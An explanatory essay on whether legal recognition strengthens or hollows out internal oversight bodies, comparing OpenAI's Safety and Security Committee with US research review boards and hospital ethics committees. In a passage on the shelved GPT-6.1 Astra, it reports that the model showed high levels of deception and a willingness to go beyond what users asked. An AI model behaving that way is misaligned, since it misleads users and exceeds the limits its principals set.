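# Does Giving Legal Recognition to Internal AI Oversight Bodies Change How They Behave?

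## What is an internal oversight body, and what can the law give it?

An internal oversight body is a committee, board or trust that an organisation creates to review its own risky decisions. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop the company from releasing a new AI model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

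Bodies of this kind are much older than the AI industry. US universities and hospitals that fall under federal research rules have an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human subjects. Many hospitals also have an ethics committee for disputes over treatment. In some places, the law requires larger workplaces to have a safety committee of workers and managers. Technology companies began setting up AI ethics boards in the 2010s and soon dissolved some of them.

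The organisation that such a body oversees, its host, usually pays for the body and often picks its members. People inside an organisation can see a plan while it is still easy to change, and they can ask the experts who drew it up. But the managers whom members may have to refuse are often the ones who appointed them.

Legal recognition is any statute, regulation or binding agreement with a public authority that names, requires, empowers or protects an internal oversight body. A power that exists only in a company's own policies doesn't count, because the people who wrote the policy can usually rewrite it. OpenAI signed such an agreement with California's Attorney General on 27 October 2025, when it was turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the OpenAI nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum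 of Understanding* (2025), neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

Some critics think companies should not decide whether to release their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of the decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. Jackson argued that governments should assess models and decide, because companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market. This argument supports adding an outside decision-maker, but it does not settle what to do with the internal ones. For instance, federal officials can suspend research at a US university, but the university still has an IRB that sees every protocol first.

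### Six forms of recognition

"Recognition" covers several quite different things that the law can supply:

- Permission to exist. South Korea's framework act on AI allows AI businesses and research institutions to establish private ethics committees, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP describes in IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.
- A duty to have the body. US federal rules bar the institutions they cover from starting most research on human subjects until an IRB has approved it.
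- Rules on membership and removal. The 2025 memorandum requires the chair of the SSC to sit on the nonprofit's board and keeps the chair off the company's board.
- Power to approve or stop. Under the same memorandum the SSC can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Supervision by a public authority. Delaware's Attorney General, who reviewed the same restructuring, receives advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
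- Legal benefits for the host. The Texas Advance Directives Act gives doctors and hospitals immunity when they withdraw life-sustaining treatment against a patient's wishes, provided they first go through a set procedure that includes a committee review.

Permission is the weakest of these. Korean companies could already set up ethics committees before the act took effect in January 2026, so the act mostly adds a name in statute and some encouragement. The introduction to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word "encourages". The committees exist to help organisations comply with national ethics principles, which the government announced in August 2026. Those principles also lack legal force, according to experts in The Korea Times' *Korea's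 AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026). A Korean company that ignores both the permission and the principles therefore breaks no rule under these provisions.

A legal duty to have a committee does more, because it applies even to hosts that would never have chosen to set one up. But if the law requires only that the committee exist, the host can still fill it with its own managers and send it nothing important. Rules on who can be a member and what the committee has the power to decide prevent this, and supervision gives someone outside the organisation a reason to notice if the host does it anyway.

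Unlike the other five forms, benefits for the host go to the organisation rather than the body. They give the host a motive to accept oversight, and the timing of the benefit affects how long that motive lasts. A hospital in Texas earns immunity with each properly conducted review. The 2025 memorandum contains no immunity, and its nearest equivalent is the Attorney General's conditional promise not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI received most of the value of that promise when the restructuring went through, but its duties towards the SSC continue for years.

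### What independence consists of

Independence means freedom from the host in three respects: who appoints and removes the members, what information they get, and whether their decisions bind. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identify five choices for a company that wants such a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. Resources affect independence mainly through information, because part-time members without their own staff can study only what the host has prepared for them.

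The power to remove a chair matters at least as much as the power to appoint one. A chair who owes nothing to management when appointed may still hesitate to refuse if management can remove them the next month. The 2025 memorandum names Kolter as the first chair and keeps the chair off the company's board, but it has no rule on the grounds for removing a chair.

An oversight body with good members and real powers may still not hear of a decision in time. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from the case that GPT-4 went into use in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal review group, had evaluated it. The witness did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because a review process protects people only if staff follow it consistently. The 2025 memorandum tries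 to keep the SSC informed by letting its chair attend all meetings of the company's board and receive all the safety information the board receives. But if managers don't tell the board about an incident, this provision won't inform the chair either.

An oversight body's power over decisions can range from giving advice, which managers can ignore, to a veto, which can stop them. Shared powers fall in between. The Decoder reported that in 2024 the SSC could delay a release "along with the full board".

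Strength in one of the three parts does little to make up for weakness in another. Members can't make much use of a veto if they learn about a product after its launch, or of excellent information if they expect to lose their seats for acting on it. A law that improves only one part may therefore change nothing that an outsider can see.

Outsiders can see an oversight body's behaviour, such as members refusing proposals, delaying them or demanding changes, disclosing problems to the public or to an authority, or resigning. They can also see whether the body survives a conflict with management with the same members and powers. Open conflicts are rare, but the outcome of one is better evidence about independence than a long run of agreeable meetings.

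None of these is a simple score. Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that besides the two formal requests, the committee had on many other occasions asked questions or wanted more data, and that this had also ended up delaying a model. A count of formal votes alone would miss those delays. It is just as easy to overrate a committee, since a high rate of refusals may reflect a reckless host or objections to the wording of forms.

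### Two accounts of what recognition does

People who expect legal recognition to help, and people who expect it to do damage, can both tell a plausible causal story.

The strengthening account starts from the fact that a host can usually abolish a committee it has created. If a committee with no legal standing refuses a profitable product, managers can dissolve it, replace its members or stop sending it papers. Members who foresee this will save their objections for the worst cases, or keep quiet. If the law instead obliges the host to keep the committee, limits the grounds for removing members and entitles them to information, members risk less by refusing, so they refuse when they think they should. If members can also take a lost argument to a public authority, managers who know this have a reason to settle the matter earlier. After a while, managers stop bringing forward proposals they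 expect the committee to reject. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expressed a similar hope, saying that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, though critics in the same article considered the agreement full of holes.

Each step in the strengthening account depends on a particular form of legal recognition. A law that merely permits a committee does not protect its members or give them access to files. The account therefore applies only to laws with certain provisions, and a law that only permits or only requires a committee is not a fair test of it.

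The hollowing-out account draws on a sociological theory from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many formal structures in organisations reflect society's ideas about how a proper organisation looks, which they called myths. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival, whether or not the structures help with its work. When the structures hinder the work, organisations turn to decoupling, which means keeping the official structures on display while the work goes on much as before. Coordination, inspection and evaluation give way to what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which people assume that a committee is doing its job and avoid checking closely.

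A law that names an oversight committee makes the committee one of these expected structures, so the host now needs to have it and be able to show it to others. The easiest way to do this is to set up a body that is only a formality, meeting the legal requirements on paper without altering the host's decisions. This can happen without anyone intending it. A manager with a deadline who schedules the committee's review for the week after the real decision has decoupled the review from the decision, perhaps without noticing. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a later review of the field, surveys research which finds that organisations also grow more alike as more of them conform to the same myths. If so, committees in very different companies should end up with very similar charters.

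Avoidance of liability pushes in the same direction. Once penalties or immunities depend on a procedure, the host's lawyers take an interest in it, mainly in whether the record would stand up in court. They also have a reason to promise less in any document that the state can enforce. The group Not For Private Gain describes a possible example. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to meet California's and the European Union's AI rules, while keeping in force the older framework it had written for itself. The group calls the newer document a watered-down version. It found provisions only in the older one, including one that assigns judgements about risk thresholds and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. The group is a critic of the company, and the older framework still applies, so this does not prove that the internal body lost any influence, but the legally enforceable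 promise leaves out the body's role. Courts can add to the problem if they accept the structure as proof of good conduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues found that US judges increasingly did this in discrimination cases.

The last step is a change in who does the reviewing. Legal procedures create records, deadlines and audits, and scientists, doctors or engineers who joined a committee to judge their colleagues' work are seldom good at handling these or fond of it, so the host hires compliance staff. These staff know the rules better than the peers did but the work less well, and their careers depend on the host. Over time they prepare the files, then filter the cases, then decide the routine ones. The committee may well become more consistent and better documented while asking fewer hard questions about risk.

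The accounts lead to different expectations about what an observer should find after a law takes effect.

| What an observer can look at | If recognition strengthens the body | If recognition hollows it out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | More of them at first, then fewer as managers drop weak proposals early | Few throughout, with little change in what managers propose |
| Delays | Longest where the risk is greatest | Longest where paperwork is missing |
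| Changes demanded | Members alter the product, the study or the treatment | Members alter forms, records and wording |
| Disclosures | Reports include disagreements and bad news | Reports list the steps that the host took |
| Resignations | Rare, because members can win arguments from inside | Either rare, because little is at stake, or in protest |
| After a conflict with management | The same members stay, with the same powers | The body stays, but its members or its agenda change |

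The number of refusals and resignations is poor evidence on its own, because a low number is consistent with both the strengthening and hollowing-out accounts. The changes that members demand and the aftermath of a conflict distinguish the accounts much better. The accounts also differ on which forms of recognition matter. If the strengthening account is right, most of the benefit should come from rules on removal, rights to information and an alert supervisor, whereas if the hollowing-out account is right, most of the damage should come from detailed procedural duties and from benefits that the host can collect by completing the procedure. Both accounts could be true of different laws, or of different parts of one law. Under either account, a committee should become a formality if the statute gives the host immunity and the committee no powers.

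### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing organisations that have a recognised committee with those that do not could credit the committee with results that come from the kind of organisation that chooses to have one. This is called a selection effect. A careful company, for example, is more likely to set up a safety committee and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway. Laws that only permit committees make the problem worse, because only willing organisations respond to them. Compulsory laws reduce it. Ontario made workplace safety committees mandatory, which let researchers compare workplaces that had embraced joint committees with workplaces on which the law had imposed them.

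The forms of recognition also tend to take effect together, as they did in the 2025 memorandum, which contains rules about who may chair the SSC, a power to halt releases, rights to information, regular meetings with the Attorney General's office, a court for disputes and a benefit for the host. If the committee behaves differently afterwards, nobody can tell which provision was responsible. The committee could already delay a release in 2024, and the memorandum describes its right of approval as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. The published accounts of Kolter's testimony do not say when or why the two formal delays took place, so the agreement may or may not have contributed to them.

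Even a delay with a known date can be hard to attribute. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked of it. Jackson described the decision as the company's own, and "seemingly unilateral". Jain's explanation is compatible with the SSC having had no part in the decision. It is also compatible with management having expected the committee to refuse and deciding first, which on the strengthening account is how a strong body would usually get its way.

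No one can directly measure the harm that a committee prevented. An AI model that is never released injures no one, and neither does a drug trial that never begins, whether or not they would have caused harm. Workplace safety is a partial exception, because injuries are frequent enough for researchers to compare rates before and after a law, or between workplaces. There is no such rate for rare and very large harms, the kind that worry people most about AI, so researchers have to study how the committee behaves instead.

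That behaviour is often secret. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC has used its authority, and the two formal requests for delay became public only through testimony in a lawsuit about something else. Outsiders learn about internal bodies disproportionately from litigation, leaks and public quarrels, which over-represent failure and conflict, and from the hosts' own statements, which under-represent them. Better evidence is more likely where a law took effect at a known date, covered both willing and unwilling organisations, and required committees to keep records that researchers could later read. Research on human subjects in the United States comes closer to these conditions than AI does, and there have been several decades in which to observe the results.

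## How did research ethics boards change once the law required them?

In the United States, the review of research on human subjects began as advice among colleagues, and federal authorities made it a legal duty between 1966 and 1981. An institutional review board (IRB) receives a study's protocol, or written plan, and the form that participants will sign. Its members judge whether the risks are as small as possible and reasonable given the expected benefits, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that about 2,300 boards were reviewing federally regulated research in 2021, and that more than half belonged to universities.

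### From colleagues' advice to federal law

The IRB's best-known ancestor is a committee at the Clinical Center, the research hospital that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened near Washington in 1953. Hospital policy required this committee, made up of the investigator's fellow doctors and scientists, to review unusually hazardous studies. The sociologist Laura Stark, who used the hospital's archives for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), argues that group review protected the institution as well as its patients, because it spread responsibility for dangerous experiments and gave NIH a defence if someone sued. Few universities had anything similar. When the physician Louis Welt surveyed departments of medicine around 1960, only a small minority had written procedures for research on people.

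In 1966 the Public Health Service, which included NIH, began requiring its grant recipients to have a committee of their colleagues review their research in advance. At the time, the Service was also running the Tuskegee study. Government doctors had observed hundreds of African American men since 1932, many of them with syphilis, and had not offered them penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The study ended only after the Associated Press exposed it in 1972.

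Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required organisations seeking federal health department funding for human research to set up an IRB. Regulations in 1974 and 1981 supplied the details. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no other tie to the institution. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not go ahead with one it has refused. Also in 1981, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs and medical devices, extended the requirement to studies outside universities and hospitals, such as trials by doctors in private practice.

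In 1991 the health department's core rules became the Common Rule, a policy shared by 17 federal agencies. All 17 have to agree to any change, which makes the rules hard to amend. They agreed on a revision in 2017 that exempted more low-risk studies from review and, from 2020, required federally funded studies conducted at several institutions to use a single board.

| Step | Form of recognition it added |
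|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center committee, 1953 | None, since the committee rested on the hospital's own policy |
| Public Health Service policy, 1966 | A duty to have the body, for institutions that wanted grants |
| National Research Act and first regulations, 1974 | The same duty in statute, rules on members and power to approve or refuse |
| Health department and FDA regulations, 1981 | Fuller rules on members, and a duty that reached privately funded trials |
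| Common Rule, 1991 | No new form, but the existing ones now applied across 17 agencies |
| Revised Common Rule, 2017 | Clearer federal supervision of boards that do not belong to the institution doing the research |

None of these steps protected board members from removal. The institution appoints them, pays for their office and can replace them. The law also doesn't give institutions the kind of immunity that Texas offers its hospitals. An institution whose board complies with the rules keeps its access to federal research money, and federal officials can withdraw that access at any time.

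### Boards at work, from the 1970s to 1998

One large survey was done before the 1974 Act and another after it. Both came after the 1966 policy, so neither can show how committees behaved with no legal duty at all. For *Research on Human Subjects* (1973), Bernard Barber and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 institutions that did biomedical research and interviewed several hundred researchers at two of them. A substantial minority of the committees had never rejected or changed a proposal. When the team showed researchers hypothetical studies, most weighed the risks carefully, but some would have approved a dangerous study with little prospect of benefit.

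Bradford Gray, Robert Cooke and Arnold Tannenbaum published the later survey in *Science* in 1978, based on work for the national commission that the 1974 Act had set up. They surveyed more than 2,000 researchers, as well as board members and participants, at 61 institutions. Boards asked for changes or more information in about half of cases or more, and almost never refused a study. Most changes concerned the consent form, yet the revised forms were on average no easier to read.

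The increase in demands for changes after the Act fits the strengthening account, but some of it may come from the questions the studies asked. Barber's team asked about committees in general, while Gray's followed individual proposals. The attention to wording seems to fit the hollowing-out account better, though a consent form is also a safeguard, because a clear paragraph about side effects can lead a patient to say no. Revisions that leave the form as hard to read as before are less likely to have that effect.

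For two decades after the Act, federal supervision stayed light. The sociologist Sarah Babb, in *Regulating Human Research* (2020), calls this the "era of approximate compliance". The statute had made boards compulsory, but the reviewers were still much the same kind of people as in 1966. Faculty volunteers ran the boards, typically with one clerical assistant. They took their ethical duties seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations.

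By the late 1990s, this arrangement could not keep up with the amount of research. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, drew on information from about 75 boards, visits to six large academic medical centres and observation of board meetings. New studies at the sites had increased by an average of 42 percent in five years, while many boards had the same staff and budget. A typical meeting at the six centres lasted about two and a half hours and covered 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of adverse events, which left less than two minutes for each item. Studies already under way got the least attention. One member said he went through the annual summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally raised no questions if none had.

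The office did not audit individual decisions, and it said it was not claiming widespread abuse of research subjects. The six centres were among the most heavily funded in the country, so their boards probably had fuller agendas than most. Still, federal supervisors could not know how well any board worked. The NIH office that oversaw the boards made one site visit between April 1997 and May 1998. It relied mainly on "assurances", written promises by institutions to follow the rules, which most board staff regarded as paperwork with no effect on what they did.

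### The suspensions of 1998 to 2001

The NIH office then became much more active. Between June 1998 and March 2000 it investigated 10 institutions on site and more than 140 others through their documents, and it made seven of them suspend some or all of their federally funded research, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000). The FDA's routine inspections of boards rose from 213 to 336 a year between 1997 and 1999.

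The halt that frightened universities most came in May 1999, when the office stopped research at Duke University Medical Center. The Duke Chronicle (1999) reported that inspectors who visited the previous December had found meetings without a quorum, inconsistent records, varying numbers of members voting on protocols, and no evidence that the board had followed the special process for research on children. Duke's director of grants and contracts and the assistant director also sat on the board, although their job was to bring in research money. Apart from the two officials' membership, nearly all the findings concerned procedure. Duke produced a plan and got permission to restart within four days. Duke Health said at the time that the regulators had also asked for more training and a second board to share the workload.

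Lingua Franca counted eight institutions whose research programmes had been halted by 2000, for violations ranging from poor records to failing to review some projects at all. Two deaths kept up the pressure. An 18-year-old died in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999, and a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. Federal officials then suspended all federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins. By that time the supervising office had moved from NIH to the department's headquarters and become the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP).

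The regulations had hardly changed, but institutions now believed they could lose their funding. They did not know exactly how to avoid this, because regulators punished violations without fully defining compliance. In Babb's account, institutions responded by interpreting every rule as conservatively as possible, which she calls "hypercompliance", and by hiring people who could master the rules. In a 2007 survey, more than half of respondents said their IRB office had three or more full-time staff. In another survey that year, the median annual cost of running an IRB at an academic medical centre was $781,224, with salaries the largest item.

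The new staff decided whether a study was exempt from review and told researchers what to rewrite before the board saw it. The more experienced staff became voting members who could approve lower-risk studies alone. Faculty members remained a majority on most boards and still debated the hard cases, but many studies no longer reached them. Staff members approved Babb's own research for the book as exempt, and she based her consent form on a template that staff had written.

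Hiring patterns are good evidence that enforcement caused much of this growth. Offices grew fastest at universities and medical centres with a lot of federally sponsored biomedical research, and much more slowly at liberal arts colleges, which had little sponsored research to lose. Enforcement probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because those universities and medical centres also had the fastest-growing workloads.

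Auditing explains why the new staff were specialists in rules and records. Federal auditors have no authority to set ethical precedents, so they mainly check that a properly formed board considered the required points and wrote everything down. In their 2010 article *Bureaucratic Ethics*, Carol Heimer and JuLeigh Petty argue that this kind of regulation replaces professional ethics, which depends on judgement, with bureaucratic ethics, which depends on following rules and documenting compliance. Babb reports a similar drift in the offices she studied, and calls it goal displacement because following the procedure becomes the aim. Offices also began applying routines designed for medical experiments to interviews and fieldwork, though no new rule required it.

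The boards carried out the procedures that auditors checked, at great expense. This differs from decoupling, in which an organisation displays a structure but works as it did before. Babb contrasts the boards with equal-opportunity offices, whose employers answer mainly to courts that reward recognisable gestures of good faith. A board kept only for display would fail a research audit, because auditors ask for evidence of the procedure behind each decision. Supervision therefore made the boards follow their procedures, but it had much less bearing on the quality of their judgement.

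Enforcement sometimes addressed substantive problems. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a case in which people who had refused to join a study complained that researchers kept contacting them. The investigation found that the board had never reviewed the recruitment methods, which included a document on persuading reluctant candidates. Boards at several investigated institutions also received more resources afterwards, and a chair who had spent years asking for a second staff member could now cite the action against Duke to support the request.

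Some other countries have made review compulsory with less of a shift towards compliance staff. In France and the United Kingdom, researchers who want to start a clinical trial typically apply through a national system, which assigns them to a government-coordinated committee. The legal scholar Edward Dove reviewed Babb's book for Jotwell and had studied the committees of Britain's National Health Service. He found that staff are crucial to the committees' work, but members still clearly play the central role. Dove adds from personal experience that full-time staff largely run the boards in Canada, where institutions have their own boards as in the United States. If Dove is right, compliance offices result more from having local boards answer to a distant regulator than from the legal duty itself.

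### Whether the boards became more independent

An IRB is one of the few university committees that can stop research, and even the university's president cannot overrule its refusal. But someone still has to check that researchers obey the board's decisions. The HHS Office of Inspector General's 1998 study cites an earlier inquiry which found that one medical device went into three times as many people as the board had approved, and that another project continued for six weeks after the board had suspended it. The boards at the six medical centres depended on what investigators chose to tell them. Officials there said the boards had seldom visited a research site in the past year.

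The boards' independence was also in doubt. A board of 15 to 20 people often had only one or two members from outside the institution, and several hospitals had placed the board inside the office that brought in research funding. At one centre, research supplied about a quarter of the operating budget, nearly $200 million. The inspector general's staff recommended requiring more outside members and having regulators stress to institutions that a board should not report to the office that brings in research funds. When the staff reviewed the boards again in 2000, after the suspensions, they found "no progress" on conflicts of interest. Many of their proposals would have required the 17 agencies to amend the Common Rule, whereas a regulator could demand better minutes immediately.

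Members may also have their own ties to the companies whose products they review. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues surveyed members at 100 institutions in 2005. The Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials* reports that 36 percent had at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year, such as research funding, consulting work or shares. One-third said their institution had no formal process for disclosing such ties, or that they knew of none. According to Times Higher Education, 15 percent said their board had considered at least one proposal from a sponsor they had a connection with. FDA guidance told members with such conflicts to disclose them and not to vote.

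More than 85 percent of the members said that their colleagues' industry ties did not influence decisions. That is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what influences their friends and even worse at judging what influences themselves. But a board with no one who has worked with industry may not understand the trials it reviews. The usual compromise is to have members disclose their industry relationships, but as late as 2009 many boards still did not require this, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members’ industry contacts often lacking* (2009).

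Campbell's team published a repeat of the survey in 2015. MDedge notes that it used the same design as the first, so the two are comparable. About a third of members still had industry ties, and the change since the first survey was too small to distinguish from chance, but members with a conflict had become more likely to disclose it. The disclosure rules seem to have increased disclosure, but they left the choice of members to the institutions, which went on choosing much the same people. A tie to a drug company differs from a tie to the host institution, but at a hospital that depends on company-funded trials, both push a member towards approval.

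### Boards that compete for customers

The law requires a board's approval, but the board doesn't have to belong to the institution doing the research. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls commercial boards independent because they have no affiliation with the organisations that conduct or sponsor the research. In 2021 they made up 2 percent of US boards but reviewed 48 percent of research on investigational drugs, up from 25 percent in 2012. The pandemic may account for part of the rise at the end of that period, because it restricted work at universities and hospitals. Four commercial boards told GAO that a protocol reached its first review in about a week, while three boards attached to institutions reported averages of roughly three to eight weeks.

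A university president cannot remove the members of a commercial board, but the board depends on fees, and a sponsor who dislikes its questions can take the next study elsewhere. In 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General described such "IRB shopping" and asked for a rule requiring sponsors to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study. Two years later, neither NIH nor the FDA had issued one.

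GAO tested how carefully such boards worked by inventing a medical device. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress that investigators wrote a deliberately vague protocol for a product to be implanted in women after surgery, forged a medical licence and a CV for the supposed researcher, and submitted everything to three commercial boards. One board approved the study unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the product, which it could have disproved by searching the FDA's public database, and never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. A member of another board called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". That board and the third asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up.

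The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB. Coast agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. Three boards are too few to show how common such approvals were, especially as the investigators had picked boards with light initial paperwork. But the other two were willing to turn down a customer under the same law and commercial pressure.

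The investigators also invented a board. They registered it with HHS through an online form and advertised it as "HHS approved", promising fast approval. A real company sent it a protocol for trials involving invasive surgery. HHS then accepted an assurance from the fictitious device company, which named the fictitious board as its reviewer. Three employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true. Even so, staff at one of the boards that turned down the device said the company's HHS number had made it look more credible.

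### The same study, different answers

Different boards often treat the same study differently, which suggests that the law did not produce a common standard. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described taking one low-risk observational study to 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, each with local board review. One board exempted the study, ten gave it an expedited review, thirty-one required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Several asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review of the evidence, found more widely that boards reviewing identical protocols sometimes demanded different and even competing revisions.

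Stark, who also observed board meetings, argues that boards diverge because members settle new cases by recalling how they handled earlier ones. Each board builds up its own precedents, so it stays fairly consistent over time but drifts away from the others. Courts avoid this drift by publishing judgments and hearing appeals, but IRBs rarely publish their reasoning, and OHRP cannot issue formal precedents.

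Careful people disagree about risk, so disagreement among boards doesn't prove carelessness. But the Veterans Affairs boards disagreed while working under the same federal rules, which undermines the idea that more paperwork brings more consistent protection. The single-board requirement of 2020 prevents such disagreement by having only one board review each study it covers. This saves time, but nobody learns whether another board would have objected. Experts told GAO that the requirement also favours commercial boards, which have more experience with studies at many sites. A university may end up relying on an outside board for its most important trials and its own board for the rest.

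### Whether participants are safer

Lura Abbott and Christine Grady's 2011 systematic review found 43 empirical studies of US boards. Most looked at how boards work, such as how long a review takes or how much decisions vary, and none measured how well boards protect participants. Federal agencies have not measured this either. When they revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of harms to research subjects, but dropped it after many commenters doubted that such a measure would be valid. A good board that oversees dangerous research in very sick patients could record more harms than a bad board that oversees questionnaires.

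It can be hard to judge whether a board handled even a single study properly. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 hospitals took part in a trial that assigned premature babies to higher or lower levels of oxygen, all within accepted guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group had an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more died. According to the Government Accountability Office, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) decided in 2013 that the board at the lead hospital, in Alabama, had approved consent forms that failed to describe these risks. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what counts as a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, which it was still finishing in January 2023.

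Critics say the system clearly burdens research, while its benefits are uncertain. The law professor Carl Schneider, in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), argues that boards delay or distort valuable research, that people die because of the medical knowledge lost, and that the boards' decisions are too arbitrary and unaccountable for better management to fix. In *Outsourcing Ethics*, a review of Babb's book published by the AAUP, the historian Zachary Schrag writes that universities get the audit trail they want while researchers get superficial training and social scientists with controversial topics face the most suspicion. He also doubts that medical participants are safe, pointing to deaths in trials and to a dirty, overcrowded testing centre whose IRB belonged to an executive's spouse.

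Babb is more favourable, taking the apparent absence of major biomedical scandals in recent decades as a sign that the system works. She calls it "a great deal better than nothing", partly because private compliance offices can survive a government hostile to regulation. Schrag answers that what counts as a scandal is a matter of opinion. The absence of scandals is also hard to credit to boards alone, since journals, funders, lawyers and the FDA all became stricter over the same period.

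The best argument for boards may be that researchers who expect questions about risk drop or redesign bad ideas before a board sees them. The strengthening account also predicts this deterrence. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* argues that the burdens of boards are well studied and their benefits are not, in part because harm that occurred is easier to document than harm that a board prevented. GAO's undercover test included a small example of deterrence, when the investigators withdrew the device from two boards after reading their questions. A real company with a weak product might have done the same.

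Boards, however, deter researchers only if they sometimes ask hard questions, and sponsors who can find an easier board have less to fear. No sizeable record exists of studies that researchers abandoned or changed because they expected objections, and such a record would be needed to settle whether boards deter researchers. Boards could collect part of it by noting what researchers withdraw after first talking with staff.

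Supervision changed the boards more visibly than any other form of recognition, but it has become sparse again. Between 2010 and 2021, OHRP completed about seven inspections a year, covering less than 1 percent of its boards, and restricted none of them. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and restricted eight boards over the whole period. The FDA's formal letters most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, as expected, since its inspectors look for those problems. GAO asked both agencies to assess whether they were inspecting enough boards and to find ways to measure how well boards protect research subjects.

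Federal regulators had made mixed progress on GAO's recommendations by December 2025, according to GAO's status page for *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The FDA had found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to visit each commercial board at least once every five years. OHRP was still developing a new way to choose boards for inspection and said staff cuts were slowing the work. HHS had held public meetings and consulted experts on four possible ways to measure how well boards protect research participants. GAO closed that recommendation as implemented, although HHS had adopted none of the four.

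## Do hospital ethics committees act differently where statute gives them powers?

US federal rules give every IRB much the same powers, so it is hard to tell how the boards would act with fewer. Hospital ethics committees allow a better comparison, because legislatures have put them in very different legal positions. They deal with disputes about treatment, most often about whether to stop a very ill patient's ventilator, feeding tube or other life support. A doctor, nurse, patient or relative asks for help, and some or all of the members discuss the case with the people involved. In most US states the committee then gives advice, which the doctor and the family can ignore. Most committees also train staff and draft hospital policies, such as the rules on resuscitation.

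### How US hospitals came to have them

In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a permanent coma whose father wanted doctors to remove her ventilator. The court allowed this if her doctors saw no reasonable possibility of recovery and a hospital ethics committee agreed. This early legal recognition of ethics committees came with immunity from civil and criminal liability for everyone who took part. The court gave the committee a medical question to answer, and New Jersey later renamed such bodies "prognosis committees". No other state's courts gave ethics committees the same authority.

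Committees spread further than the immunity did. In 1983 a presidential commission on medical ethics encouraged hospitals to try using committees for decisions about patients who could not decide for themselves. Hoffmann and Tarzian, in *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees*, cite American Hospital Association surveys in which the share of hospitals with a committee rose from 26 percent in 1983 to 60 percent in 1985. The starting point is uncertain, since *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016) puts the 1983 figure at 1 percent. By 1998 the share was above 90 percent.

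Hoffmann and Tarzian suggest that accreditation was the strongest motive for forming committees. In 1992 the Joint Commission, a private body whose approval most US hospitals seek, began to require a mechanism for resolving ethical dilemmas in patient care. But according to the hospital association's figures, most hospitals already had a committee in 1985, so the requirement can explain only the later growth in their number.

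### Committees that only advise

The physician Ellen Fox and colleagues have twice surveyed a random sample of 600 US general hospitals about ethics consultation, the part of an ethics committee's work that deals with individual patients. In the first survey, from 1999 and 2000, 81 percent of hospitals, and all those with more than 400 beds, had a consultation service. The median service handled three cases a year. Fewer than half of the consultants had any formal training, and one in 20 had a certificate or graduate degree in bioethics, according to Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation*.

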